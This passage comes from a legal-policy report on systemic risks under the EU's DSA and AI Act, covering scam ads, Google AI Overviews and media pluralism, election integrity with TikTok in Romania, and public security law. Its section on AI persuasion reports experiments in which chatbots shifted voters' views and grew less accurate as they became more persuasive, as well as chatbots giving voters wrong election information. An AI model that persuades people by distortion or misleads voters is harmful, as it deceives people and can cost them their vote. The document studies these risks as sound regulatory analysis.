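The findings on consumers are the most concrete. Companies, civil society organisations and the Board's own members all identified financial scams, especially in advertisements, as one of the most prominent and recurrent risks of the year. The regulators describe techniques such as invented doctors, misused state emblems, countdown timers with no real deadline, and miracle products advertised as the "astronauts' secret formula". The public archives of advertisements that the DSA requires were a useful source for this work.

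Some organisations complained that platforms delete individual scam advertisements but leave the accounts behind them open, so the same people advertise again. If a platform reported deleting a million advertisements, most of them placed by a few hundred networks, a regulator would learn more from the number of networks still active than from the number of deletions.

### Media pluralism and Google's AI Overviews

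Most of the seven rights protect identifiable people. Media pluralism, which Article 11(2) of the Charter protects alongside media freedom, also protects the range of independent news sources that people share. Readers of one closed newspaper can turn to another, but if thirty close, everyone has fewer independent accounts of events to compare. No single reader has an obvious legal claim over that loss, so a duty to assess systemic risk matters more here than for a wrongly deleted post.

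The main test of that duty so far is Google's AI Overviews, the AI-generated answers above the ordinary links in its search results. Xu, Iqbal and Montgomery (2026) put their reach at over 2 billion users. They describe a shift in editorial power, because a search engine that used to rank sources now writes a single answer, and they add that users may not realise AI generated it.

Publishers worry mainly that readers no longer click through to their sites. In September 2025, an alliance of German media companies, associations and NGOs complained about Google's AI Overviews to the Bundesnetzagentur, the national regulator for the DSA (Brooker, 2025, *German media groups file complaint against Google AI Overviews*). According to heise online's *AI summaries*, the alliance wanted the Commission to open proceedings over harm to media diversity, freedom of expression and democratic debate.

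One member of the alliance, the Berlin-based NGO AlgorithmWatch, then tried to obtain the evidence. In *Are Google AI Overviews killing media pluralism?*, AlgorithmWatch argues that producing reliable information will stop being a viable business if readers stay on Google. In its tests that September, several overviews had named Olaf Scholz as German chancellor, months after he left office. Later tests returned fewer overviews on politics. AlgorithmWatch couldn't tell whether the complaint had caused the change.

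On 30 October 2025, AlgorithmWatch asked for Google's internal data on how many people still visit websites after a search and how many just read the overview. It used Article 40(4) of the DSA, which had become usable that week. Under this procedure, non-commercial researchers apply to a national regulator, which checks whether the request meets the conditions and concerns a systemic risk. If the company refuses, for instance to protect trade secrets, the regulator can mediate.

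There is no public sign that Google has handed over these figures. AlgorithmWatch has published a different study, of 4,480 election-related searches before three German state elections in September 2026. Renascence's *Google AI Overviews on Elections Found Inconsistent, Narrow* (2026) reports that overviews appeared inconsistently and relied on a narrow set of sources, with a disproportionate share from YouTube, which Google owns. Reuter (2026), in *Informationsroulette bei den Landtagswahlen*, stresses that Google's practice was opaque and hard to follow. The study is relevant to pluralism because it concerns which sources reach readers, but it doesn't show how many readers still reach the sources' own websites, which was the original question.

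Better evidence on that question comes from the business researchers Saharsh Agarwal and Ananya Sen, who found that AI Overviews cut clicks to publishers by 40% without making searches measurably better for users. Radsch (2026) argues in *No Cure Without Evidence?* that this finding gives regulators the proof they lacked.

The evidence proves that publishers get fewer clicks. To show that this reduces pluralism, one must also show that publishers lose income, that some of them close or cut their reporting, and that nothing comparable replaces them. The effect is also likely to be uneven. If visits from search fell by 40%, a regional paper that gets half its visits from search would lose 20% of its total visits, while a national paper that gets a tenth of its visits from search would lose 4%. These figures are invented, but they show why an average for all publishers could hide the loss of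 small and local outlets, which matters most for pluralism.

According to *Google's AI Overviews face EU compliance review under EU's DSA* (Ferrari, 2025), the Commission said that Google had submitted an ad hoc risk assessment before the EU launch. AlgorithmWatch called the assessment's details "mysterious". The Board's report states that companies must publish ad hoc assessments too, but publishing them after launch doesn't help anyone who wants to challenge a feature before millions of people use it.

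Regulators have since examined the overviews under several laws. Reuters reported that Italy's communications authority, AGCOM, asked the Commission in April 2026 to assess AI Overviews and the more conversational AI Mode under the DSA, after a complaint from newspaper publishers. AGCOM's president, Giacomo Lasorella, told a conference that the German authority had already made such a request, according to Il Sole 24 Ore. heise online's *Fewer clicks on the web?* reports that the Commission was also examining the feature under the European Media Freedom Act, which protects people's access to a range of independent media. In July 2026 a joint body of Germany's media regulators decided that national media law also applies to the overviews (Digital Policy Alert, *Commission on Licensing and Supervision issued decision finding German media law applicable*, 2026).

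The Commission opened a formal investigation into Google in December 2025, but under competition law. Bloomberg Law's *Google Hit by EU Abuse of Dominance Probe Over AI Tools* (2025) reports that it concerns unfair terms for content creators and a possible advantage for Google's own AI. Rijo's *Google faces EU complaint from five French publisher groups over AI Overviews* (2026) reports that the five groups added evidence after AI Overviews launched in France in July 2026, and that the fine could reach 10% of Google's worldwide revenue.

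A competition case may help publishers, but it protects a different interest from media pluralism. Google could perhaps settle the case by paying for the articles it uses. If the payments depended on traffic, most of the money would go to the largest publishers, and a town's only newspaper might still close. An assessment of media pluralism under the DSA would have to cover that newspaper.

### The objection to scoring rights

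Del Campo and colleagues think the DSA makes a basic mistake by treating harm to rights as one category of risk among several. Article 34 lists it next to illegal content and public health, and companies then rate all of these risks on the same scales. Human rights law instead treats rights as the standard by which to judge everything else.

Such scales seem poorly suited to rights, because a score adds up effects across a population, while a right exists partly to protect individuals whose interests that total would outweigh. Suppose a spam filter makes a network slightly more pleasant for 60 million people but wrongly blocks 3,000 speakers of a small minority language. As with the blackmailed teenagers, a score based on prevalence would put the problem in the lowest band. A judge applying the proportionality test would want to know why the filter fails in that language and what fixing it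 would require, and would give little weight to the other users' mild satisfaction.

Risk management also ends with a residual risk that the company decides to accept. This makes sense for late deliveries. But if a company wrongly closes someone's account, that person's complaint is just as strong even if the company's error rate was within its target for the year.

A severity rating also leaves out the reasons for a restriction, which mostly determine whether it is lawful. Ten thousand deletions may be lawful if courts ordered them but unlawful if they were made because an official disliked the opinions expressed, even though the same number of people are affected.

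Defenders of the DSA can reply that risk assessment doesn't replace the older protections. The Board notes that platforms must still give users reasons for moderation decisions, and that users can still complain to the platform, take the dispute to a certified out-of-court body, or go to court. Unlike these remedies, an assessment can find a faulty filter before it has blocked anyone, which lets the platform fix it even for people who would never have complained.

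The remedies do need the help, because decisions by out-of-court bodies aren't binding, and some organisations told the Board that platforms often fail to implement them. If a feed stops showing a user's posts, the user may never learn that there is something to complain about. For media pluralism, it can be unclear who the complainant would be, as the AI Overviews show.

Courts regularly compare rights, so critics cannot object to every such comparison. The last stage of the proportionality test weighs a measure's benefits against its disadvantages. Unlike a score, the test requires the measure to pass earlier stages first. A measure fails if it destroys the essence of a right, however large the benefit, or if it restricts speech needlessly, even slightly.

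So the reply works against the claim that the DSA abolishes rights, but it doesn't justify the scores. A sensible compromise would be to use scores only to decide what to investigate first. The company could then leave an effect on a right as it is only if it gave written reasons that follow the proportionality test, with separate figures for the groups most affected. In the spam filter example, the low score might delay the investigation, but the company could not use it as a reason to keep blocking 3,000 people.

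Del Campo and colleagues propose similar changes. They would use existing human rights law to interpret each category of risk, set explicit benchmarks for proportionality, and connect the duties to the UN's standards for business. They also want companies to treat governments as a possible source of risk. One of their examples is a warning that Thierry Breton, then the EU commissioner for the internal market, gave Elon Musk about content that might incite violence or hatred, shortly before Musk broadcast a conversation with Donald Trump. Such official pressure can lead a platform to delete lawful speech, so it belongs in an assessment of risks to expression. But a company that recorded pressure from the Commission would have to submit that record to the Commission itself, which can fine the company.

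## Civic discourse and elections

Article 34(1)(c) of the European Parliament and Council's *Digital Services Act* (DSA, 2022) requires very large platforms and search engines to assess negative effects on "civic discourse and electoral processes". An election has dates, candidates, rules and an official result, so a company can at least tell what it has to protect. Civic discourse is harder to delimit because it lacks these features, and the DSA doesn't define it. Recital 82 only repeats the two terms and adds "democratic processes".

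### A narrow and a broad reading

On a narrow reading, the phrase covers the integrity of elections. A platform would look for false polling dates, fake accounts that promote a candidate, threats against voters and covert campaigns by foreign states, mostly in the months around a vote. On a broad reading, civic discourse is the ongoing debate in which people find out what is happening, argue about it and put pressure on their governments. The platform would also have to ask whether its feed hides local politics, rewards contempt or drives some groups out of the conversation.

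Suppose that, two years before the next election, a social network starts recommending fewer political posts because users who see them close the app sooner. Nobody has lied or broken a rule, so on the narrow reading the network has little to assess. On the broad reading, the change may be the company's largest effect on civic discourse in years, since a small campaign group can no longer reach people who don't already follow it.

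The wording of Article 34 favours reading "civic discourse" broadly, because the term would add little if it meant only debate about elections. Liberties' *Identifying, analysing, assessing and mitigating potential negative effects on civic discourse* also separates civic discourse from elections. It derives risks to civic discourse from the qualities that public debate needs for a democracy to function well, and it identifies electoral risks by period. This gives an assessor a starting point, but people disagree about which qualities debate needs. Some want a calm exchange of reasons, while others regard angry protest as healthy. *The Politics of Risk in the Digital Services Act* argues that there is no value-free way to understand "civic discourse" or to measure how platforms affect it.

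The same article helps explain why the narrow reading dominates in practice. Articles 34 and 35 do not mention disinformation, which is false or misleading content that people spread to deceive others or to gain money or power. The recitals mention it only as an example. Politicians, researchers, journalists and campaigners nonetheless came to treat it as a central systemic risk over years of working on it together. Scientists still disagree about how common it is online and how much it affects people's views or behaviour. Disinformation also suits the format of a risk assessment because a company can count the false posts it deleted, but has no comparable figure for people who have stopped taking part in a debate.

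### The Commission's election guidelines

The Commission's guidance has also followed the narrow reading. The *Commission Guidelines for providers of Very Large Online Platforms* (2024) appeared shortly before that year's European Parliament elections and remain relevant to later ones. They cover national and European elections, and also regional and local elections and referendums if the platform finds a risk to them in its own assessment.

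The guidelines recommend that platforms have measures in place at least one to six months before an electoral period and keep them for at least a month after the election. In a country with a six-week campaign and one national election every four years, a platform that chose the shortest option would have the measures in place for about three and a half months out of every 48.

Many of the recommended measures add information without removing users' posts. Platforms should link to official instructions on how and where to vote, label government-controlled accounts, attach fact-checkers' findings to disinformation, and prompt users to read an article before they share it. The guidelines also suggest "inoculation", in which a game or short video shows people a manipulation technique before they meet it in a real campaign. Platforms should also consider setting up a dedicated team for each election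 that includes people who know the country and its language.

Only one sentence covers debate between elections. Under it, platforms "may consider" keeping measures of general use to protect public debate outside electoral periods, taking into account the effect on fundamental rights. Companies can therefore adopt the broad reading, but they don't have to.

Later additions have mostly added detail to the narrow reading. In February 2025, a voluntary code on disinformation became the first official code of conduct under the DSA, which makes it authoritative guidance on reducing risks, according to *The Politics of Risk in the Digital Services Act*. The EU's regulation on political advertising, which the guidelines still described as forthcoming, has applied in full since October 2025. Romania's regulator also held a stress test with platforms, national authorities and civil society groups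 in March 2025, according to Romania Insider's *European Commission still investigating TikTok's interference in Romania's cancelled 2024 elections* (2026).

### How seven services describe the risk

The companies' own assessments rarely go beyond elections either. In *Civic Discourse and Electoral Processes in the Risk Assessment and Mitigation Measures*, Reich and Calabrese (2025) analysed the first published reports for Facebook, Instagram, Google Search, YouTube, TikTok and X. The follow-up by Liberties and EPD covers the reports published in November 2025 and adds LinkedIn. It rates each company on four benchmarks, on a five-point scale from "very weak" to "very strong".

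| Company | Examines its own design as a cause of risk | Takes a broad view of civic discourse | Lets outsiders check whether measures work | Is open about its teams and consultations |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Meta (Facebook, Instagram) | Weak | Weak | Very weak | Weak |
| Google (Search, YouTube) | Weak | Limited | Weak | Limited |
| LinkedIn | Limited | Weak | Weak | Limited |
| TikTok | Limited | Weak | Weak | Weak |
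| X | Limited | Limited | Weak | Weak |

No company received a "strong" rating on any benchmark. Most of the reports treat civic discourse as a problem of false content around elections, which they attribute to "bad actors". They contain little about whether users encounter opposing views, whether minorities withdraw from debate, or whether lawful posts gradually damage it.

X was clearer than the other companies about chilling effects, in which fear stops people from speaking, and about selective exposure, in which people see mainly what they already agree with. YouTube recognised voter suppression and harassment. LinkedIn considered whether its design might make harm worse, but largely concluded that its professional character keeps the risk down, even though people increasingly use it for political debate and advocacy. The reports on Facebook and Instagram were almost identical, which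 is hard to justify because Instagram has many young users and its political content depends heavily on influencers.

Liberties and EPD, advocacy organisations that favour the broad reading, chose the benchmarks and gave the ratings. A low rating for breadth therefore partly reflects a disagreement about what the law requires. Their finding on mitigation depends less on that disagreement. The companies published no baseline figures or measurable results, so readers can't tell whether the measures work, even against fake accounts and false polling dates, which both readings cover.

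### What the Board counts as a risk to civic discourse

In its second report, the European Board for Digital Services says that risks to civic discourse are most acute during elections but are also relevant at other times. Its examples are mainly electoral and include wrong dates for voting or registration, false information about who may vote or how to fill in a ballot, and baseless claims that an election was rigged or cancelled. The Board also lists foreign interference, voter intimidation, and attacks on public figures, including candidates, officials, journalists, scientists and fact-checkers. Some organisations reported videos filmed inside voting booths, which are illegal in some member states. Others pointed out that disinformation can also lower trust in public authorities among people too young to vote.

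The Board also says that risk to civic discourse is "not a catch-all category" for speech that makes debate unpleasant or adversarial. A platform can point to damage to public debate if a politician's opponents publish her home address, but it can't point to unpleasantness alone if they fill her page with sarcastic but lawful comments.

Nearly all the main entries describe what hostile users do. The platforms' own choices appear mostly in a separate list of risk factors, where the Board reports the views of civil society organisations. Some say that paying creators for engagement finances false and divisive posts. Others object to restrictions on the visibility of political content, arguing that freedom of expression on a large platform includes the ability to be seen. The Board reports this objection without endorsing it. A campaign group could raise the same objection against the network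 that recommends fewer political posts.

### TikTok and Romania's 2024 presidential election

The Commission's investigation of TikTok could show what the duty requires in an actual election. On 24 November 2024 Călin Georgescu, an independent nationalist who had been a fringe candidate, won the first round of Romania's presidential election. The Constitutional Court annulled the result on 6 December, relying partly on findings by the Romanian intelligence services that Russian operations had manipulated social media in Georgescu's favour (Albert, 2024, *TikTok and the Romanian elections*). The court applied Romanian electoral law, and whether TikTok had met its duties under the DSA is a separate question.

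The Commission took up that question on 17 December 2024, when it opened formal proceedings against TikTok. The European Commission's *Commission opens formal proceedings against TikTok on election risks* (2024) describes two suspected failures. TikTok may not have dealt properly with the risk that fake or automated accounts would manipulate its recommender system, and its policies on political advertising and paid political content may have been inadequate. TikTok bans political advertisements, but there was evidence that paid Romanian influencers had got around the ban. In both areas, the Commission is examining whether TikTok took account of the regional and linguistic features of national elections. If its suspicions are correct, TikTok has breached its duties both to assess risks and to reduce them.

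There is good evidence that someone tried to manipulate the platform. According to Romania Insider, TikTok reported a network of 27,217 accounts that used a seller of fake engagement to promote Georgescu and the AUR party through mass comments in December 2024. The evidence about the recommender system is harder to interpret. In an experiment by the campaign group Global Witness, TikTok's "For You" feed strongly favoured Georgescu over his rival Elena Lasconi. Albert notes that ordinary users' interest in Georgescu may have caused some of the difference.

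Nobody has established how many votes the manipulation changed, but the Commission doesn't need to, because Articles 34 and 35 concern whether TikTok identified a foreseeable risk and took reasonable measures against it. Income Magazine's *TikTok riscă amenzi de până la 6% din cifra de afaceri* reports that TikTok removed more than 5,500 pieces of election-related content from late October 2024 and six covert influence networks aimed at Romanians during that year. Outsiders can't tell from these figures whether TikTok did enough, because they don't know how much it missed.

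There is also no agreed standard for how much a platform must do. TikTok's auditor, KPMG, gave no opinion on this part of the company's 2024 risk management, saying it lacked documents showing the reasons or benchmarks behind the Commission's proceedings. The Commission was still investigating whether TikTok had done enough. The Board, which could have suggested criteria, has declined to evaluate anyone's compliance.

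The manipulation extended beyond TikTok. According to an investigation Albert describes, the messaging service Telegram served as a command centre for Georgescu's campaign. Thousands of volunteers received material there and were told to personalise it before posting it elsewhere, so that spam filters wouldn't recognise the copies. The Commission has not designated Telegram as a very large platform, so Telegram has no duty to assess its part in this. TikTok could still assess how well its own filters detect thousands of slightly different versions of the same video.

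The case is still open after two years. In January 2026 the Commission told two Romanian members of the European Parliament that it was still collecting facts and reviewing evidence. The two members called its reaction "unacceptably slow". In October 2026 Commission spokesperson Thomas Regnier told Romanian journalists that the investigation now uses evidence from other European elections, according to Income Magazine. The Commission's list of enforcement actions, updated on 6 November 2026, shows no finding or decision on these proceedings.

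The Commission has moved faster on other subjects, issuing five sets of preliminary findings against TikTok since it opened the election case. The first, described in the European Audiovisual Observatory's *European Commission preliminarily findings*, concerned the company's advertising archive, and the second concerned researchers' access to data. The other three concerned addictive design, the protection of minors, and "rabbit holes" of content that can harm mental health. A regulator can check for itself whether an advertising archive has a working search function, but to judge TikTok's conduct in Romania it needs internal records and a view of what a diligent platform would have done.

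The DSA sets no deadline for such a case, though the Commission can impose interim measures while it investigates. Romania has meanwhile held its repeat election, for which TikTok announced a team of 120 experts and took steps to detect and label political accounts better. The proceedings may therefore have changed the company's behaviour even without a finding. But other platforms still have no decision on whether such steps would have been enough in November 2024.

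### How persuasive AI models are

For general-purpose AI models, Recital 110 of the AI Act mentions negative effects on democratic processes as an example of systemic risk. The only risk of this kind that the Code of Practice requires every signatory to assess is harmful manipulation, the strategic distortion of what large populations or powerful decision-makers believe or do. Two large experiments published in December 2025 suggest that this risk belongs in the Code.

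In *Persuading voters using human–artificial intelligence dialogues*, Lin and colleagues (2025) had 2,306 Americans talk to a chatbot that argued for either Kamala Harris or Donald Trump before the 2024 presidential election. The pro-Harris chatbot moved likely Trump voters 3.9 points towards Harris on a 100-point scale, and the pro-Trump chatbot moved likely Harris voters about 1.5 points towards Trump. In similar experiments with 1,530 Canadians and 2,118 Poles, opposition voters moved by about 10 points.

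In *The levers of political persuasion with conversational artificial intelligence*, Hackenburg and colleagues (2025) studied what makes conversational AI politically persuasive by testing 19 models on 707 political issues with 76,977 people in the United Kingdom. Training a model specifically to persuade made it up to 51% more persuasive, and better prompting made it up to 27% more persuasive. Making the model larger or giving it personal information about the user had smaller effects. The most persuasive models made a large number of factual claims, and the methods that made models more persuasive also made those claims less accurate.

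These figures don't translate directly into votes. The participants had agreed to talk to a chatbot about politics, whereas a voter at home can close the window after the first sentence. A shift of 3.9 points on an attitude scale doesn't mean that 3.9% of people change their vote, since most people whose attitudes shift stay on the same side. But the effects are large for political persuasion, and a campaign could hold millions of these conversations at once.

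The second experiment also creates a difficulty for the Code. If training and prompting matter more than size, a campaign could make a fairly modest model good at persuasion. Part of the risk would then not be specific to the most advanced models, and a provider could give that same reason for excluding discrimination from its assessment. Harmful manipulation doesn't have to be specific to those models to be included, because the Code names it.

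The definition applies less clearly to a model that persuades people with accurate facts. A chatbot that changes a voter's mind with true statements about a tax plan does what a good canvasser does. If it picks only the facts that favour one side and conceals who is paying for it, "distortion" is a fair description even though every statement is true. A provider that tests only for false claims would miss this kind of distortion.

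### Wrong answers without a strategy

A model can also harm an election when nobody is trying to influence the vote. A chatbot may tell a voter the wrong date or rules, and the voter may never learn of the error.

Democracy Reporting International, which monitors elections, told the European Board for Digital Services that several chatbots had given inaccurate or invented information about candidates, parties, procedures and eligibility to vote. None consistently sent users to an official source. These failures occurred when people asked basic questions and were not trying to trick the model.

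If a million voters each asked a chatbot one question about how to vote and one answer in ten were wrong (both figures are invented), 100,000 voters would get wrong information. Some would notice the error, and some errors would be trivial, but other voters might arrive at their polling station after it had closed.

These errors are not harmful manipulation as the Code defines it, because they follow no strategy. If someone instructed the same model to give one party's supporters the wrong polling day, the provider would have to treat that as part of a mandatory risk. A voter who stays at home because of a false date loses their vote either way, but deliberate deception is more likely to change who wins because it can target one side, while accidental errors may cancel out between the parties.

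The provider still has to consider accidental errors under the Code's open-ended route, whose examples include democratic processes. It could then argue that the risk isn't specific to advanced capabilities. Older chatbots also gave false polling dates, and better models may well do so less often. As with discrimination, the counter-argument is that people trust a more fluent model more and so check its answers less. A provider could investigate this by measuring how often users of old and new models go on to open an official page.

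Article 34 of the DSA covers negative effects on electoral processes that stem from the design or functioning of a service, even if they are not part of anyone's strategy. A search engine that states the wrong polling date has such an effect. On 31 August 2026 the Commission designated ChatGPT as a very large search engine, so its provider will have to assess these errors once the duties begin. As a simple remedy, the election guidelines already recommend directing voters to the electoral authority.

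### The objection that officials can press against lawful speech

Much of what people call disinformation is more disputed than a wrong polling date, and a duty to reduce its effects gives the Commission influence over lawful political speech. The Republican-led Judiciary Committee of the US House of Representatives has been the most vocal in making this objection. In two staff reports, both titled *The Foreign Censorship Threat* and published in July 2025 and February 2026, it accuses the Commission of using the DSA, supposedly voluntary codes and private meetings to make platforms suppress lawful political speech, including before national elections. The second report also uses TikTok's correspondence with the Commission to question the claim that a Russian campaign had promoted Georgescu.

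The Commission calls the accusation of censorship unfounded and says that the DSA doesn't require platforms to remove lawful content and that most removals happen under the companies' own terms. The DSA's text supports the first point. In its election guidelines, the Commission also tells platforms to take particular account of freedom of expression. Its fines on Temu and AliExpress were against online shops and didn't concern political speech.

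The complaint also covers informal pressure, such as a letter or a meeting, because a company that the Commission can fine has reason to listen to its officials. When the war in Gaza began in 2023, Thierry Breton, the commissioner who later sent Elon Musk a warning, publicly urged platforms to remove more disinformation and more content related to Hamas. *The Politics of Risk in the Digital Services Act* reports that civil society organisations, and reportedly some of the Commission's own staff, criticised this as encouragement to suppress speech that officials found objectionable. Such pressure is hard to challenge in court because it produces no decision for a judge to review.

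In his briefing to the Romanian journalists, Regnier said that the Commission doesn't care who wins elections and wants only citizens to determine the result, but also that it would of course prefer a "European" party, presumably meaning a pro-European one. Such a preference makes it harder for a regulator that supervises platforms during elections to persuade the other side's voters that it is neutral, though the remark isn't evidence that politics influences the TikTok case.

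Martin Husovec, whose content-neutral rule Del Campo and colleagues discuss, argues that the DSA does not inevitably turn the Commission into a "Ministry of Truth". In his view, parliaments decide what people may not say, and the Commission only helps to enforce those decisions. It can therefore demand measures against specific content only if that content is illegal, and must stay content-neutral towards lawful disinformation. Even a proportionate restriction would be unlawful if the Commission had no power to impose it. Companies remain free to adopt stricter rules of their own, within the limits of Article 14(4).

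The line is not always easy to draw. Husovec considers fact-checking and labels acceptable because they help users judge for themselves, but he concedes that even a fact-check restricts someone's expression to some degree. A fact-checker also has to judge what a post says before labelling it. Requiring platforms to offer fact-checks from several independent organisations would reduce the problem but not remove it.

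The suspected failures in Romania fit within Husovec's limit. TikTok could detect fake accounts and enforce its ban on paid political posts equally for every candidate, and the Commission could find a breach without judging Georgescu's opinions. The broad reading of civic discourse can also respect the limit. To assess the network that recommends fewer political posts, a regulator would need to know how much less often people see them and which kinds of group lose their audience. It could ask the company to give users a choice of feed without having to decide which posts deserved to be seen.

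## Public security and safety

Article 34(1)(c) of the DSA groups public security with civic discourse and elections, and the AI Act lists it as one of five protected interests. Neither law defines the term. The best guide is the case law of the EU's highest court, which has interpreted it for decades because member states may restrict free movement to protect public security.

### What the Court of Justice means by public security

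In a leading judgment, *Land Baden-Württemberg v Panagiotis Tsakouridis* (2010), the Court of Justice of the EU had to decide what "public security" includes. The case concerned a Greek citizen born in Germany, whom the regional authorities wanted to expel after a German court sentenced him to six and a half years in prison for dealing drugs as part of an organised group. EU law allows the expulsion of someone who has lived in a country for ten years only on "imperative grounds of public security".

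The Court of Justice of the EU has held that public security covers both the internal and the external security of a member state. Drawing on earlier cases, the Court listed threats to the functioning of institutions and essential public services, threats to the survival of the population, serious disturbances to foreign relations or peace between nations, and risks to military interests.

A lower German court had read the term about that narrowly and annulled the expulsion. Advocate General Bot, who advised the Court of Justice of the EU, proposed a wider meaning that would include serious threats to a fundamental interest of society. The judges also went beyond the list, holding that organised drug trafficking could be intense enough to threaten the "calm and physical security" of the population or a large part of it. They left the German courts to decide whether this dealer's conduct was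 serious enough.

In *P. I. v Oberbürgermeisterin der Stadt Remscheid* (2012), the Court of Justice of the EU extended this reasoning to a man who had sexually abused a child for years and belonged to no criminal organisation. Member states may treat such crimes as a threat to public security if the offender committed them in a particularly serious way. The judges accepted that security needs vary by country and over time. But governments must interpret "public security" strictly and can't determine its scope without any control by the EU institutions.

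The Court of Justice of the EU's *Judgment of the Court in Case C-106/22* (2023) limits what counts as public security. Hungary had blocked the takeover of a quarry to protect the local supply of gravel, sand and clay to builders. The judges held that this supply is not a fundamental interest of society, unlike the supply of petroleum, telecommunications and energy. An assessor can use the same distinction to classify a cyberattack that cuts off a region's phone network as a threat to public security, but not one that stops gravel deliveries, even though the latter is a serious problem for builders.

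These cases concern governments that wanted to expel someone or block a purchase, which is a good reason to interpret public security strictly. Article 34 of the DSA uses the term to decide what a company has to examine, and a broad reading at that stage gives the company some extra work but doesn't expel anyone or block a purchase. The judgments don't settle whether the term has to mean the same thing in both settings. It would be reasonable to read it broadly when assessing risks and strictly when a mitigation measure restricts what people can say or do.

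### How national security and safety differ from it

Under Article 4(2) of the Treaty on European Union, national security remains the sole responsibility of each member state. In its 2020 *La Quadrature du Net* judgment, the Court of Justice of the EU described national security as the state's interest in protecting its essential functions and the fundamental interests of society from terrorism and other activities that could seriously destabilise the country. The court distinguished such threats from the general risk of disturbances, even serious ones, that affect public security.

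A country that faces a genuine and serious threat to national security may require telecoms companies to keep all their users' traffic and location data for a limited time, subject to review by a court or independent body. A threat to public security doesn't justify such sweeping measures.

The boundary between public security and national security is blurred because terrorism threatens both. An intelligence service that spies on a terrorist cell with its own equipment acts outside EU law. A government that orders a phone company to store data for the same purpose must follow EU law, because the order requires a private company to act. A platform that hosts the cell's recruitment videos must assess the risk under the DSA, and it can't skip the assessment on the grounds that terrorism is a matter for national governments. The AI Act excludes AI systems that serve exclusively military, defence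 or national security purposes, but the provider of a general-purpose model sold to the public keeps its duties even if an army also uses the model.

Safety appears only in the AI Act's list of interests, and the Act does not define it either. Lawyers normally use the word for protection against physical harm, including accidents. Safety differs from public security mainly in how much of society is in danger. If a model that helps to run a waterworks adds too much chlorine and 40 people fall ill, that is a failure of safety, but the town still has water and its institutions still work. If the same fault shuts down the waterworks of several cities, it also threatens public security. This is true even if nobody intended harm, because the Court's list refers only to the survival of the population and the functioning of services.

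Platforms deal with safety more indirectly. Article 34 requires them to assess dangerous products as a form of illegal content, and serious harm to a person's physical well-being under category (d), but it doesn't require them to assess industrial accidents as such.

### Riots, terrorism and panic on platforms

The second report of the European Board for Digital Services shows how platforms and civil society organisations interpret public security. Their examples include posts that incite or glorify riots or attacks on people, property and infrastructure, and graphic images of violence that implicitly encourage retaliation against a minority. Some users present old footage of a bombing or mass shooting as if it were happening now. This is hard for platforms to detect because the footage is real, and harder still if someone has altered it. Others spread rumours that food, fuel, running water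 or cash machines are about to run out, which can cause real shortages if enough people believe them and start hoarding.

Recommender systems can make all of this worse by spreading a post before anyone has flagged it. Speed matters more for riots than for most other risks. A call to loot a shopping centre at eight o'clock might reach 200,000 people by seven. If moderators delete it at nine, the platform's statistics will still count it as a successful removal, even though the deletion came an hour after the looting was due to start.

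LinkedIn includes terrorist recruitment, funding and training under public security, and mentions that a member might advertise a job that facilitates terrorism. Instagram reports that foreign influence operations and coordinated fake accounts persist. The Board puts foreign interference under civic discourse and covers terrorist content in a separate section under illegal content, so two platforms with the same problem may report it under different headings.

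Some of these examples fall well short of threatening the population's survival, but the case law supports including riots because *La Quadrature du Net* refers to tensions and disturbances as matters of public security. It gives less support to treating every violent or unpleasant video as a security risk. A platform should be able to explain how the material could lead to disorder or disrupt a service.

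In October 2026, protests in France over living costs and fuel prices led to damage to shops and public buildings. According to EconoTimes' *EU Defends Peaceful Protest in France, Urges Platforms to Curb Incitement* (2026), the European Commission insisted that peaceful protest must be protected and left policing to the French authorities. It urged platforms to deal with the amplification of calls for violence, but announced no finding or formal proceeding. Rees's *Violences urbaines* (2026) reports that France's digital minister then questioned the main social networks about their measures, and that police received data.

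The French government also considered blocking social networks. Anadolu Agency's *France reportedly asked telecom operators to prepare for social media restrictions* (2026) describes a letter, revealed by the French outlet Blast, in which the prime minister asked operators to be ready to block TikTok, Instagram, Snapchat and X if protests turned violent. The government wanted to block them only on mobile phones in specific areas. The operators had reservations and replied that they couldn't do it at short notice. *Loi "casseurs-payeurs"* (Rahmoune, 2026) describes a proposed amendment that would allow networks that fail to moderate calls for "insurrection" to be suspended within an hour. TikTok, Instagram and Snapchat responded by asking the French regulator, Arcom, to clarify the legal basis, according to *Face aux risques de coupures demandées par l'État, TikTok, Instagram et Snapchat*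 (Musset, 2026).

Blocking social networks to prevent violence is technically possible but faces tight legal limits in both French and European law, according to RTL's *Couper les réseaux sociaux pour empêcher les violences* (2026). Article 51 of the DSA allows access to a service to be cut off only as a last resort, when regulators have exhausted their other powers and a court orders the restriction. The necessity test is also hard to pass, because a block that stops calls to loot a shopping centre also stops residents from warning each other to stay away and journalists from showing what the police are doing. Slowing the spread of new posts about the area, or staffing the moderation team properly for a weekend of announced protests, would restrict much less.

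### The crisis powers in Article 36

The DSA's emergency procedure gives the Commission less power than the French amendment would give the state. Article 36, reproduced in Prighter's *Crisis response mechanism*, applies only when "extraordinary circumstances" lead to a serious threat to public security or public health across the EU or significant parts of it. The recital reproduced by the law firm Hannes Snellman lists armed conflicts, terrorism, natural disasters and pandemics as possible causes.

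Once the Board has recommended action, the Commission can order companies to assess and limit their contribution to the threat and to report on the results of their measures. The Commission must publish its decision. The required actions can last up to three months, and the Commission can extend them by up to three more if the Board recommends it.

The company chooses the measures. If the Commission finds them ineffective or disproportionate, it can consult the Board and then require the company to review them, but it can't use Article 36 to order a platform to delete a particular video or shut down in Marseille. The Commission must monitor the measures and report to the Board at least monthly.

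While legislators were still negotiating the mechanism, *EU*, a joint statement by the free-speech group ARTICLE 19 and other organisations, expressed serious concerns about it and about its late appearance in closed-door talks. The adopted limits on time and content partly address the general worry about emergency powers, but the definition of a crisis remains open to argument. France has about 15% of the EU's population, so it is surely a "significant part" of the Union. It is much less clear whether damage to shops and public buildings in several cities is also an extraordinary and serious threat to public security, and the Board and the Commission would have to decide that within days.

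Prighter's *Crisis protocols* describes a voluntary alternative under Article 48. The Board can recommend that the Commission start work on protocols that platforms draw up and test in advance, again only for extraordinary circumstances affecting public security or public health. Smaller platforms can also take part, which matters in a riot because the organisers may well use a service that the Commission has never designated.

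### Weapons and cyberattacks in AI assessments

To assess risks to public security, platforms look at what people are posting, while AI providers consider what their models could enable someone to do. Two of the four risks named in the Code of Practice closely fit the Court's definition of public security. Weapons of mass destruction threaten the survival of the population, and large cyberattacks threaten institutions and essential services.

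According to Samwald and colleagues, providers should assess a model together with the software it may foreseeably run in and the computing power available to it, because these can determine what it does in practice. A model that can only describe a flaw in a power station's software becomes more dangerous if it is given a tool that lets it send commands. The Code also encourages safeguards precise enough to reduce biological risks without unduly weakening a model's usefulness for medicine. Refusing every question about viruses, for example, would turn away vaccine developers.

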